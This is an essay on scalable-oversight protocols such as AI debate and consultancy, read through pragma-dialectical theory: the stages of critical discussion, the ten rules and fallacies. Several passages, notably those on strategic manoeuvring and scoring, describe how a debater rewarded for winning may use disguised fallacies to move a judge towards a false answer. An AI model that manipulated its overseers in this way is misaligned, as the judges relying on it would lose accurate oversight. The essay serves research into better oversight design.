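# Critical discussion as a template for AI oversight dialogues: stages, rules, fallacies and human judges

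## Oversight dialogues and the model of critical discussion

In an oversight dialogue, one or more AI systems argue about a question so that a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, can decide it or reward the right answer during training. Researchers study such dialogues because AI systems now produce answers that the people relying on them cannot check unaided. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation from the University of Amsterdam, describes how two parties who disagree can resolve their difference reasonably. Its central ideal model, the critical discussion, has four stages and a set of rules. The theory is relevant to oversight because anyone who designs an oversight dialogue has to decide who must prove what and when an argument is over, and the Amsterdam school has worked on both questions since the 1970s. Its founders developed it decades before today's language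 models existed, with lawyers, policy-makers and academics in mind.

### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. When they cannot, training rewards answers that merely sound true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Researchers call the general problem of supervising models in such cases scalable oversight.

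Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. A harder kind of task is answering questions where the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to judge that criticism, which may also be flawed, as may any criticism of it. The paper proposed turning this regress into a game between two systems, with the person giving a verdict at the end.

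Debate is an oversight dialogue in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge. Its simplest form has five parts.

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees only one path through the considerations for and against each destination. The scheme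 assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues' clearest example of why one path might be enough comes from arithmetic. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after a manageable number of rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In terms of complexity theory, let H be a judge who can do only quick computations on a question q. With one adviser supplying evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. Once an opponent may reply with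 y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and with enough rounds the judge can decide anything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it assumes two perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes.

Eight years later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight. Theorists have meanwhile concentrated on rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. This rule-making grew out of complexity theory and owes little to the study of how people argue.

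The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In the version Michael and colleagues introduced, there are two candidate answers and an even chance that the consultant must defend the wrong one. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where one expert of uncertain honesty faces one rater. A person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

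### Pragma-dialectics

Van Eemeren (2017) recounts in *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices* that he and Rob Grootendorst started studying argumentation in the early 1970s and were showing their model to practitioners by the end of that decade. Their book *Speech Acts in Argumentative Discussions* followed in 1984. They thought a steady turnover of opinions was healthy, so they wanted a sensible way to move from one difference of opinion to the next rather than an end to disagreement.

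In the name, "dialectical" refers to a regulated exchange of moves between two parties. "Pragma" comes from pragmatics, the linguistic study of meaning in context, and reflects the idea that people who argue are performing speech acts, meaning that they do things by saying things. Visser, Bex and colleagues (2011), in *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument interchange format*, set out which acts matter. A speaker uses an assertion to advance a position or a reason, a commissive to take on a commitment, such as accepting a premise, and a directive to request something from the other party, typically a defence of what they have just said. Either party may also request or give a definition.

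Each of these acts can leave a party with a public commitment, which is a proposition that the party has asserted or conceded and must answer for until it retracts it. Van Eemeren and Garssen, in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, teach students to look at the roles and obligations that speakers have openly taken on, not at their deeper motives. This focus suits AI systems rather well, since people can hold a model to what it has asserted without knowing what it believes. It is also a limitation, because a dishonest debater can keep its commitments consistent.

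A standpoint is the position a party takes on a disputed proposition and may have to defend. The protagonist defends it, and the antagonist doubts or attacks it without necessarily holding the opposite view. They go through four stages, only one of which consists of exchanging arguments. *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (2006) counts the model's coverage of more than this exchange among its merits.

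In the **confrontation stage**, the parties establish that they disagree and what they disagree about. Alice says that Alaska is the best destination, and Bob doubts it. If Bob only doubts her claim, Alice alone has a standpoint to defend, and pragma-dialecticians call the difference non-mixed. If Bob maintains that Alaska is not the best destination, the difference is mixed, and each must defend a standpoint when the other asks.

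In the **opening stage** the parties work out whether they share enough common ground to argue. They agree on starting points, which are the facts, values, definitions and procedures that both accept, and decide who will play which role. Alice and Bob might agree on a budget and a departure date, on warmth mattering more than scenery, and on the passport office's website as the authority on passports. Visser and colleagues give looking something up in an encyclopedia as an example of an agreed check. Once the discussion is under way, neither party may reopen these terms within it, and any dispute about the rules needs a separate discussion.

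In the **argumentation stage**, the protagonist gives reasons, and the antagonist accepts or questions them. The antagonist can question a reason's content or its force. For example, Bob can deny that the passport will be late, or he can accept that it will be and deny that it matters. When the parties dispute the content, they first see whether the proposition is among their starting points. If it is not, they apply a check they agreed on earlier or hold a smaller discussion about that proposition alone.

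In the **concluding stage**, the parties determine the outcome between themselves. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, a difference of opinion is resolved only when the protagonist gives up the standpoint or the antagonist gives up the doubt. Giving up a standpoint does not establish its opposite. If Alice gives up her standpoint on Alaska, nobody has yet shown that Alaska is a bad choice or that Bali is a good one. Visser and colleagues note that arguing for the opposite would take another critical discussion.

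The model is an ideal to compare real discussions with. Real arguers jump about and leave things out, and the opening stage in particular often stays implicit. An analyst who applies the model therefore reconstructs the conversation first, dropping what is irrelevant, supplying what the speakers left unsaid, and putting the pieces in order. The first practitioners to see the model were sceptical. Lawyers, policy-makers and academics asked what they could learn from it about argument in their own fields, and van Eemeren admits that he and Grootendorst had no adequate answer at the time. The later answer was to describe how each practice's own conventions fill the four stages. In a civil law case, for instance, a well-defined dispute serves as the confrontation stage, largely codified rules and explicit concessions serve as the opening stage, and a judge's reasoned settlement serves as the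 concluding stage.

Like a court case, an oversight dialogue has a judge, while the ideal model of critical discussion has none. A verdict ends a lawsuit whether or not the loser has changed their mind, so it settles the difference of opinion without resolving it in van Eemeren and Garssen's sense. A designer who uses the model for AI systems is therefore adapting it, much as pragma-dialecticians do for the courts.

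The rules of critical discussion are assessed by two standards, which *The Making of Argumentation Theory* (van Eemeren and van Haaften, 2023) traces to the philosopher Crawshay-Williams in 1957. Problem validity is how well a rule helps to resolve differences of opinion, and conventional validity is how far the people who argue accept the rule. A rule can meet one standard and fail the other. A community might accept that the eldest speaker has the last word, though this does nothing to test anyone's standpoint. A requirement to write every inference in formal logic might test standpoints thoroughly, but everybody might reject it.

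Van Eemeren and his colleagues check problem validity by asking whether the rules exclude the traditional fallacies, which in their theory are moves that break a rule and so hinder resolution. They test conventional validity with experiments, and van Eemeren reports that ordinary people's judgements generally agree with the rules tested. A designer of oversight dialogues also has to know whether judges reach the true answer more often, which neither kind of validity establishes. Two parties can follow every rule and resolve their difference, yet both be wrong because they shared a false starting point.

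### Where debate and critical discussion line up

The protocol of Michael and colleagues is representative of standard debate on a realistic task. Two debaters have read a short story that the judge has not. The experimenters assign each debater one of two answers to a question about the story. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, then take turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotations that the software highlights for the judge. After each round the judge gives a probability for each answer and either ends the debate or takes a small penalty to continue. This kind of debate compares with the four stages as follows.

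| Stage | What the parties do in a critical discussion | Counterpart in a standard AI debate | What debate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Find out that they disagree, and about what | The experimenter supplies a question and two rival answers | A check that the debaters have found the real point of disagreement |
| Opening | Agree on starting points, procedure and roles | The designer fixes the turn order, the length limits and the status of quotations | Agreement between the debaters on facts, definitions and who must prove what |
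| Argumentation | Give reasons and question them | Alternating statements, quotations, the judge's questions | A duty to answer the other side's challenge |
| Concluding | Withdraw the standpoint or the doubt | The judge picks a winner or states a final probability | A way to concede or retract without losing |

Despite its name, a debater's "opening statement" belongs to the argumentation stage, since it already argues for an answer. The pragma-dialectical opening stage is mostly absent, and the designer supplies what there is of it. Traces of it appear later, when judges in Michael and colleagues' protocol use their turns to place, in effect, burdens of proof on debaters who have already committed to a line of argument.

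The scoring discourages concession. Each of these debaters receives the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gives their answer. A debater whose answer ends at 90% scores about −0.15, and one whose answer ends at 10% scores about −3.3. Someone defending a false answer gains nothing by admitting it. Irving and colleagues also discouraged concession in the original game, where a debater who switches to a better answer halfway through ("Wait, no...Hawaii!") ought to lose. They acknowledge that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they were interested in fully trained players, who would have opened with their best answer.

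One exception is the debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), which instructs each side to adopt the other's valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion, and lists willingness to do so among the judge's priorities. The same prompt also assigns each debater an answer to defend, which is in tension with that instruction. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) goes further and places language models in a formal persuasion dialogue with separate moves for claiming, asking why, conceding and retracting.

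Consultancy fits the roles of a critical discussion better than debate does, because the consultant is a protagonist and the judge is an antagonist who can doubt an answer without defending another. Yet judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right less often in consultancy than in debate, so a closer fit to the model does not guarantee accuracy. The most likely reason for the judges' lower accuracy is that the ideal model presupposes an antagonist who can criticise competently, and a judge who has not read the story can hardly ask for the passage that the consultant is hiding.

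### How near existing work comes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an oversight protocol built on all four stages, though several projects have done part of this work.

One of them, Mitchell's *Debating with Robots*, applied the four stages to a debate after the event. On 21 November 2019 the Cambridge Union debated the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. Each team had two human speakers and one unit of Project Debater, IBM's debating program, which drew its speeches from about 1,100 short arguments that people had submitted online. Mitchell puts the choice of motion and the gathering of arguments in the confrontation stage, and the first speech on each side, both by Project Debater, in the opening stage. The human speakers' main speeches form the argumentation stage, and the audience's questions and vote form the concluding stage. The side in favour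 of AI won with 51%.

Mitchell finds that the debate fits the model closely, and notes that the organisers of a public debate largely isolate the disagreement, as experimenters do in AI debate. His account of the opening stage is less convincing. Project Debater's two speeches each made five claims, and Mitchell lists no premise that both sides had agreed to accept. He counts the speeches as opening moves because they set out initial positions, but on Visser and colleagues' account the opening stage has to produce agreement on premises and procedures. If the speeches are counted as arguments instead, little remains in the Cambridge opening stage beyond the house conventions. Some common ground emerged later, when Harish Natarajan, the third speaker for the opposition, called the economic upheaval from AI doing people's jobs "a realistic problem", but the format had no step for the two sides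 to record the point and build on it. The debate also did not test oversight, because the motion had no known right answer against which to check the vote.

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, used the stages of critical discussion to identify faults in ChatGPT's answers and then to propose a different design. Posing as a child, they asked ChatGPT how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone, and it gave them a list of persuasive tactics. They found something missing at every stage. ChatGPT did not question the child's position, did not ask for the reasons behind it, gave arguments on only one side, and left the standpoint unchanged. They propose a model designed to argue with its users. A single prompt creates four "parrots", which respectively challenge starting points, rebut arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. They tried the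 prompt on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and in the sample dialogue Llama used only two of the four parrots.

This position paper gives example conversations but does not measure whether anyone reasoned better afterwards. The roles also differ from those in an oversight dialogue, where the AI holds the standpoint and the person has to find out whether it is true. In the smartphone dialogue, the user holds the standpoint and the AI plays antagonist to exercise the user's critical thinking. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026), in *ARGSBASE*, have since built an interface in a similar spirit, with a moderator agent that assigns roles and turns to several language models. The interface also keeps a running summary of what the participants agree on, which is part of the opening stage that standard debate lacks.

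Visser and colleagues had already proposed in 2011 that the rules of critical discussion could serve as a protocol for software agents testing one agent's standpoint. Visser (2016), in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, then turned the model into three successively richer dialogue games, with rules for how to begin, which moves are allowed and when, what commitments each move creates, and when the game ends. He wanted to prepare the way for tools for people who analyse arguments, but no dedicated software existed when he wrote. The 2011 proposal also covers only the elementary case of a single, non-mixed difference, in which one party defends a standpoint and the other only doubts it. A debate between two assigned answers is mixed, because each side defends its own standpoint, so a designer would have to combine two such games or extend the rules.

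The closest experimental work, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), cites van Eemeren and replaces the judge's ruling with mediation, in which the disputing parties try to reach a consensus themselves.

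## The ten rules and the fallacies that break them

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst set out critical discussion as a procedure of fifteen rules that specify who may do what at each point. In *Código de conducta para discutidores razonables* (2010), a Spanish translation of a chapter from their 2004 book, they consider this procedure too technical for ordinary discussants and offer a code of conduct for practical use. Its ten rules, nicknamed the ten commandments, cover only the moves that hinder a resolution.

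### The code of conduct

The table gives the ten rules in the order of the 2004 book, with the validity rule seventh and the argument scheme rule eighth. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) keeps that order. Versions from 1992 and 1996 swap these two rules. Some textbooks use the name "burden-of-proof rule" for the obligation to defend.

The last column comes from an imaginary debate in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about whether a software update is safe to install. Alice says it is safe, and Bob says it is not, because it can delete files on older computers.

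| Rule | Stage | What it protects | Fallacies that break it | A violation in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom: neither party may stop the other from stating or doubting a standpoint | Confrontation | The chance to bring the disagreement into the open | Threats, appeals to pity, personal attacks, declaring a standpoint taboo or beyond question | Alice: "Bob is an outdated model, so you can skip his objections." |
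| 2. Obligation to defend: whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request | Opening | The antagonist's claim to an answer | Shifting or evading the burden of proof | Alice: "Any engineer can see that the update is safe." |
| 3. Standpoint: an attack must address the standpoint that the other party really advanced | Any | A shared subject | Straw man | Bob: "Alice believes that no update ever fails." |
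| 4. Relevance: a defence must consist of arguments that bear on the standpoint | Argumentation | Defence by reasons | Irrelevant argument, playing on emotions, parading one's own qualities | Alice: "It is safe, because it adds features that users wanted." |
| 5. Unexpressed premise: parties must own what they left implicit and not exaggerate what the other left implicit | Argumentation | A fair reading of incomplete arguments | Denying or magnifying an unexpressed premise | Alice: "I said it passed the tests. I never said the tests were any good." |
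| 6. Starting point: nobody may invent or deny an agreed starting point | Argumentation, using what the opening stage settled | Common ground | False common ground, loaded questions, circular reasoning | Alice, falsely: "As Bob has agreed, the tests covered older computers." |
| 7. Validity: reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid | Argumentation | The link between explicit premises and conclusion | Affirming the consequent, denying the antecedent, composition, division | Bob: "Faulty updates cause crashes. This computer crashed, so the update is faulty." |
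| 8. Argument scheme: other reasoning must use a suitable pattern, such as analogy, and use it correctly | Argumentation | The strength of everyday arguments | Hasty generalisation, false analogy, slippery slope, appeals to popularity or to a false authority | Alice: "It ran well on one old laptop, so it will run well on all of them." |
| 9. Concluding: a failed defence ends the standpoint, and a conclusive defence ends the doubt | Concluding | An outcome that fits the arguments | Refusing to retract, overstating a success, *ad ignorantiam* (treating a claim as true because the opposite has not been proved) | Alice: "Bob has not proved any harm, so the update is safe." |
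| 10. Language use: parties must speak clearly and interpret each other fairly | All | Mutual understanding | Unclarity, ambiguity | Bob: "The update has issues." |

The code is for parties who want to resolve their own disagreement, yet several of these fallacies work mainly on an audience. According to the textbook chapter *Fallacies (1)*, people who play on emotions usually want to win over a third party, and a personal attack succeeds by convincing listeners that the opponent is not worth hearing. In an oversight dialogue, that third party is the judge. Alice cannot silence Bob, because the software gives him his turn, but she can make the judge read it carelessly. A straw man works best on people who do not know what the opponent originally said, so a written transcript that the judge can check gives some protection.

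Violations that involve implicit content are harder to catch. In one of the textbook's examples, Jerome says that a man may not like dogs very much, because he has a cat. Heather asks whether he thinks that everyone with a cat hates dogs. She has turned a cautious guess into a universal claim, and mild dislike into hatred. Protagonists can make the opposite mistake by denying a premise they implied, saying "I never said that", as Alice does about the tests. To apply the unexpressed premise rule, somebody first has to work out which premises an argument leaves unstated, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

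A speaker can also introduce a false starting point without asserting it. If Bob asks why the developers hid the failed tests, a judge who has not seen the tests may believe that some failed. *Fallacies (1)* recommends splitting such a question in two, so that Bob would first have to ask whether any tests failed. The starting point rule concerns what the parties have agreed to, and they need not believe all of it. They may accept a proposition temporarily to see whether it has absurd consequences.

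A protagonist who has successfully defended a standpoint need not defend it again against the same antagonist unless the starting points or the rules have changed. A protagonist also need not defend a standpoint against an opponent who refuses to commit to anything. Without these limits, an antagonist could keep a discussion going forever by asking the same question. But a protagonist can also evade the obligation to defend in ways that are easy to miss, for instance by wording a standpoint so that nothing could count against it. The textbook's example is "Men are basically hunters". If someone points to a man who does not hunt, the protagonist can reply that he is not a real man or is not following his nature. Alice could evade objections in the same way by claiming that "the update is fundamentally safe".

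Both the number and the wording of the validity rule have changed. The 1996 wording allowed any argument that was valid or could be made valid by stating its unexpressed premises. Almost every argument passes that test, since one can always add the premise "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion". The later wording applies the validity rule only to reasoning that a party has spelled out in full, and leaves everything else to the argument scheme rule. Debaters who write ordinary prose seldom spell out a complete deduction, so most arguments in an AI debate should fall under the argument scheme rule.

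### The fifteen rules behind the ten

The code tells discussants what to avoid. It does not tell them whose turn it is or how to settle a dispute about a premise, which a working dialogue also needs. The longer procedure does, and Visser and colleagues go through it rule by rule. In outline:

- Rules 1 to 3 let anyone advance or doubt any standpoint, whatever the topic or the speaker's status. A doubter may demand a defence, and the other party must give one if the doubter accepts some shared premises and rules.
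- Rules 4 and 5 fix the roles of protagonist and antagonist and have the parties agree, before they start arguing, on what will count as a successful attack or defence.
- Rules 6 to 9 cover the arguments themselves. They say how to check a disputed premise or inference, and when a defence is conclusive. An antagonist who wants to defeat a standpoint has to defeat every argument for it.
- Rules 10 to 12 give the antagonist a continuing right to attack, and the protagonist a continuing right to defend or to withdraw an argument and try another.
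- Rule 13 makes the parties take turns and forbids them to repeat themselves.
- Rule 14 says who has to retract what at the end.
- Rule 15 entitles either party to ask for a clarification, which the other must supply.

The ten rules match the fifteen rules only loosely. In their footnotes, van Eemeren and Grootendorst link each of the ten to one or more of the fifteen. They link the concluding rule to rule 14, the language use rule to rule 15, and the unexpressed premise, validity and argument scheme rules all to rules 8 and 9.

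None of the footnotes mentions rule 11, the protagonist's right to keep defending. *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002), a conference paper on where the rules come from, identifies the same gap with a different argument. It argues that a duty to defend a standpoint implies a right to defend it, which the code never states. Without that right, a debate format that gives Bob the last word lets him make an attack that Alice has no chance to answer, and neither of them has broken any of the ten rules.

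The procedure has also changed. Lumer (2006), in *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, compares the 1984 version, which had seventeen rules, with the 2004 version. The 1984 version allowed only deductive arguments, while the 2004 version admits other argument schemes and lets a protagonist argue for a disputed premise. To Lumer's surprise, van Eemeren and Grootendorst dropped joint observation from the listed ways of checking such a premise. In the debate about the update, joint observation would be the obvious check, since somebody could install the update on an old computer and look. The parties can still agree on such a test in the opening stage, but they have to think of it themselves.

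Lumer's more basic complaint is that the antagonist can ask for reasons but cannot present evidence that the thesis is false, because the procedure covers only non-mixed differences. Bob would have to leave out that the update deletes files, which is the most useful thing he knows.

A designer can use the ten rules as instructions for a rule checker, which is a program, model or person that looks for violations without deciding the question under discussion. Software that runs the dialogue needs something closer to the set of fifteen rules, so *The Formalization of Critical Discussion* (2017) starts from that set.

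### Fallacies as broken rules

Logic textbooks used to define fallacies as "arguments that seem valid but are not valid". In *Rhetoric in a dialectical framework*, van Eemeren contrasts this with the broader pragma-dialectical definition, which also covers moves that contain no inference, such as a threat, which can stop someone from voicing a doubt. Validity remains one of the standards, but it applies only in the argumentation stage, to moves presented as logical reasoning.

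The new definition splits some familiar categories of fallacy. The clearest case in van Eemeren and Garssen is *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the wrongful appeal to authority, which they show covers violations of three rules. Suppose Bob asks Alice to defend her claim and she answers, "You can take it from me that the update is safe." She breaks the obligation to defend by offering a personal guarantee instead of a defence. If she agrees to give reasons but talks only about her excellent record, she breaks the relevance rule. If she cites a famous surgeon's opinion of the software, she gives a recognised kind of argument but breaks the argument scheme rule, because the surgeon is no expert on software. A rule checker told to flag "appeals to authority" would therefore have to detect refusals to argue, judge relevance, and check a source's expertise.

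*Fallacies (1)* also identifies two mistakes in *ad ignorantiam*. In the textbook's example, a mother says that parents must never hit children, because the children lose trust in society and later hit others. The father replies that nobody has proved this, so an occasional slap can do no harm. First, he treats the weakness of the mother's argument as if it relieved him of defending his own standpoint. Second, he assumes that a claim must be either established or false, when the reasonable response to a failed defence may be to take no position.

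Pragma-dialecticians say this violates the concluding rule, because the father concludes too much from the outcome. Nearly the same words can break a different rule earlier in a discussion. If Bob asks Alice for a defence and she replies, "Prove that it isn't safe," she shifts the burden of proof onto him, which violates the obligation to defend. A rule checker given only the sentence, without its place in the discussion, cannot identify which rule was broken.

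In a debate where the experimenter guarantees that exactly one of two answers is right, showing that one is false establishes the other. But treating a failed defence as a refutation is still a mistake, since a debater with the right answer may have argued badly. Judges in a two-answer debate are especially likely to make this mistake because they cannot take the neutral position the theory recommends. If they can give probabilities, they can at least stay near 50%.

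Three kinds of personal attack break the freedom rule, since each is a way of disqualifying the opponent as someone worth listening to. An abusive attack presents the opponent as stupid or dishonest. A circumstantial attack casts suspicion on their motives, and a *tu quoque* ("you too") points to a conflict between what they say now and what they have said or done elsewhere.

A debater may point out an inconsistency between two statements from the same discussion. *Fallacies (1)* regards doing so as a necessary part of evaluating the arguments. The restriction to one discussion is useful for AI debate, where copies of one model may defend opposite answers on different occasions. Alice may quote Bob's second turn against his fourth, but she commits a *tu quoque* if she quotes what the same model argued in another debate, because that model was defending whatever answer it had been given.

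The theory named some violations that previously had no name. Van Eemeren and Garssen's list includes declaring a standpoint sacrosanct, denying an unexpressed premise, presenting a premise as self-evident, and "making an absolute of the success of the defence". The last is a constant temptation in oversight. A protagonist who wins has shown that the standpoint can be defended from the agreed starting points, and the antagonist must then withdraw their doubt. Anyone who infers from this that the standpoint is true breaks the concluding rule. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie (2021) still sort fallacies by the same rules.

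Whether a move is acceptable can depend on its context. A lawyer in a criminal trial may properly ask whether a witness is reliable, but the same question would usually be out of place in an academic debate. Some institutions also restrict moves that the rules allow. The freedom rule gives everyone an unconditional right to challenge a standpoint. *Reasonableness in context* (2014) reports an example from the legal scholar Feteris in which courts limit that right by setting time limits for appeals, so that the winner can eventually rely on the judgment. Word limits and a fixed number of rounds restrict AI debaters in much the same way, also for practical reasons.

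*Fallacies And Context-Dependence* (2006) treats this variation as a theoretical challenge to dialectical theories, since it is not obvious how general rules can produce different verdicts on similar moves. In *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, van Eemeren summarizes the Amsterdam answer, which is that the norms stay the same but the criteria for meeting them vary to some extent. Some moves, such as misquoting an authority, fail everywhere. For the rest, the designer of an oversight dialogue has to write the criteria, because no established practice supplies them. Attacks on motive are a good place to start. In a debate with assigned answers, "Bob was told to defend this answer" gives the judge no reason to prefer either debater, however damaging it sounds, because Alice was assigned her answer too.

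### Strategic manoeuvring

The original theory described what reasonable discussants do but did less to explain why unreasonable moves so often succeed. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser filled this gap with strategic manoeuvring, the effort to win a discussion while still appearing to keep its rules. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels trace it to the tension arguers face between having to follow the procedures that make a discussion reasonable and wanting their own standpoint to prevail. *Argumentative patterns in discourse* adds that winning is often, "and often perhaps primarily", what they are after.

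In every strategic manoeuvre, an arguer selects from the points available at that stage, adapts them to the audience, and chooses how to present them. Suppose the update does delete files on older computers and Alice has to defend it anyway. She can talk about the thousand tests it passed and leave Bob to bring up the older computers. If the judge works at a hospital, she can emphasise the protection of patient records. She can also say that "a small number of legacy devices may see unexpected file changes", which is accurate but makes the problem sound minor. None of this necessarily breaks a rule, and honest advocates do the same kind of thing. In the theory's terms, the manoeuvring derails when the wish to win leads an arguer to break a rule. If Bob asks about the older computers and Alice falsely replies that they already settled that point, she violates the starting point rule.

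Arguers can gain an advantage at every stage. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, they try to define the disagreement to suit themselves, obtain convenient starting points, pick the arguments that work best, and steer the conclusion towards the result they want. A rule checker that covered only the exchange of arguments would miss bias in how a debater framed the question.

Van Eemeren and Garssen give several reasons why violations are hard to see. People tend to presume that someone who offers reasons has thought the matter through. A fallacy also resembles a sound move of the same kind, as an abusive attack on a speaker resembles a fair challenge to a false expert. Some moves are neither clearly sound nor clearly fallacious, and textbooks tend to leave these out. Arguers exploit these doubtful cases by making a fallacious move look like a sound one. They may phrase a threat as advice,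 for instance, and in experiments ordinary people judged threats phrased this way less unreasonable than open ones.

One such disguise is the phrase "should be regarded as". Undesirable consequences can be a good reason not to do something, but they cannot show that a factual claim is false, and the phrase can blur this difference. "The update should be regarded as safe, because otherwise nobody will install it" could be a policy recommendation, for which the reason is at least relevant, or a claim about what the update does to files, for which it is not. A charitable judge will hear the recommendation and may then give Alice credit for the factual claim.

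A debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to manoeuvre like this. Under the scoring that Michael and colleagues used, raising the judge's final probability for a false answer from 10% to 30% adds about 1.6 points to the debater's score, whatever persuaded the judge. A fallacy lowers the debater's score only if the judge notices it and marks the answer down. Training on such a score should therefore discourage blatant fallacies but not disguised ones, which it may even encourage. A debater with the right answer also gains from a fallacy that the judge misses.

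A debater can do all of this without intending to deceive. *Fallacies (1)* points out that people do not always break the rules on purpose, and the theory classes a move as a fallacy by its effect on the discussion.

### Where the rules get their authority

A debater or a designer needs a reason to accept these ten rules over some other list. *The Rabbit In The Hat* addresses this by comparing them with eleven rules that James Johnson published in *Logic and Rhetoric* in 1962. Johnson advised his readers to stay calm, look up established facts instead of arguing about them, and admit their mistakes. He justified this advice by saying that argumentation exists to discover the truth. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules state what parties must and may not do, which requires a stronger justification than advice does.

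They cannot derive the rules from something more certain, because they accept the Münchhausen trilemma, the argument that any attempt at a final justification goes on for ever, runs in a circle, or stops at an arbitrary point. Instead, they adopt the view from Karl Popper's philosophy of science that an opinion becomes credible by surviving criticism. A critical discussion organises such criticism between two parties, and the rules are meant to keep it reasonable. The justification for the rules is therefore practical. People who want to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits should accept them because they serve that purpose.

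Van Eemeren and Grootendorst support the rules by showing which traditional fallacies each one excludes. This would be circular if "fallacy" meant only "whatever the rules forbid", but the traditional list is much older than the rules, so the match is some evidence for them. It shows only that the rules agree with a long-standing catalogue of bad arguments, not that discussions go better when people follow them. *The Rabbit In The Hat* identifies a different circularity, which is that the idea of a critical discussion is supposed to determine which rules we need, while the rules define what a critical discussion is. The paper does not treat this as fatal, since each new rule also makes the idea more precise, but it looks for a firmer connection between the rules.

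It finds one by restating the rules as rights. For example, if Alice advances a standpoint, Bob has a right to have her defend it. The paper then borrows the principle from moral and legal philosophy that people who hold a right generally take on a duty in return, and that people who bear a duty acquire a right. Citizens who may vote, for instance, must not stop others from voting. The paper applies this principle to two of the ten rules.

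1. The freedom rule gives everyone a right to advance standpoints. The price is a duty to defend them, which is the obligation to defend.
2. The freedom rule also gives everyone a right to doubt. The price is a duty to criticise what the other party really said, which is the standpoint rule. If critics have to be relevant, it is only fair that defenders should be too, and this gives the relevance rule.
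3. The concluding rule obliges people to give way to a conclusive defence. In return they have a right that the defence be a good one. It must be valid, clear, open about its unstated premises and built on a proper argument scheme, and it must start from premises they accept. These requirements yield the other five rules.

So eight of the rules follow from the other two, which need separate support. The derivation is not a proof, since according to the paper the principle connecting rights and duties depends on a background of goals and trade-offs. The step to the relevance rule, for example, relies on a general sense of fairness. Still, the derivation shows that someone who accepts the freedom rule and the concluding rule would find it awkward to reject the rest.

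Standard AI debate puts no duty on the debaters to concede. If, as the derivation implies, people get a right to good arguments in exchange for a duty to concede, then Alice and Bob have no such right against each other. The judge does have one, because the judge must reach a verdict based on their arguments. In an oversight dialogue, it would therefore make sense to treat the rules on validity, argument schemes, starting points, implicit premises and clear language as obligations that both debaters owe to the judge. The judge could then object to a violation that neither debater had complained about, such as a bad analogy they both rely on.

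The practical justification has a related difficulty, since it is meant for people who want to resolve a disagreement. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat this attitude as a separate condition. They call the rules first-order conditions for a critical discussion. Second-order conditions concern the participants' state of mind, such as a readiness to express opinions and listen to others, and third-order conditions concern their circumstances, including relations of power. A debater trained to win does not meet the second-order conditions in any ordinary sense. The designer is the one who wants the question resolved, and has to use the format, the scoring or a rule checker to give the debaters a reason to follow the rules.

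Lumer objects to the purpose of the rules, which is to eliminate differences of opinion. He argues that van Eemeren and Grootendorst never show that their rules are the best means to this end, and that the rules probably are not. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a professional mediator quietly finds out which party gives in more easily and then works on that party. This might produce agreement faster than any critical discussion, but the rules leave no room for such methods. Lumer concludes that the rules appeal to us because they serve a different ideal, forming justified beliefs, which the official theory does not acknowledge.

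Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say that the main purpose of a critical discussion is to test standpoints as severely as possible, not to maximise agreement. A mediator who gets agreement by wearing down the weaker party has not tested the standpoints.

Lumer's other objection is harder to answer. In pragma-dialectics, the parties agree on their premises and on what counts as a good inference. They could therefore agree to accept the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely) or to admit only arguments with an even number of premises. Lumer argues that whether a rule of argument leads from true premises to true conclusions is an objective fact, like whether a machine works, and that agreement can't change it. He would replace plain consensus with justified consensus, in which the parties share good reasons as well as a conclusion.

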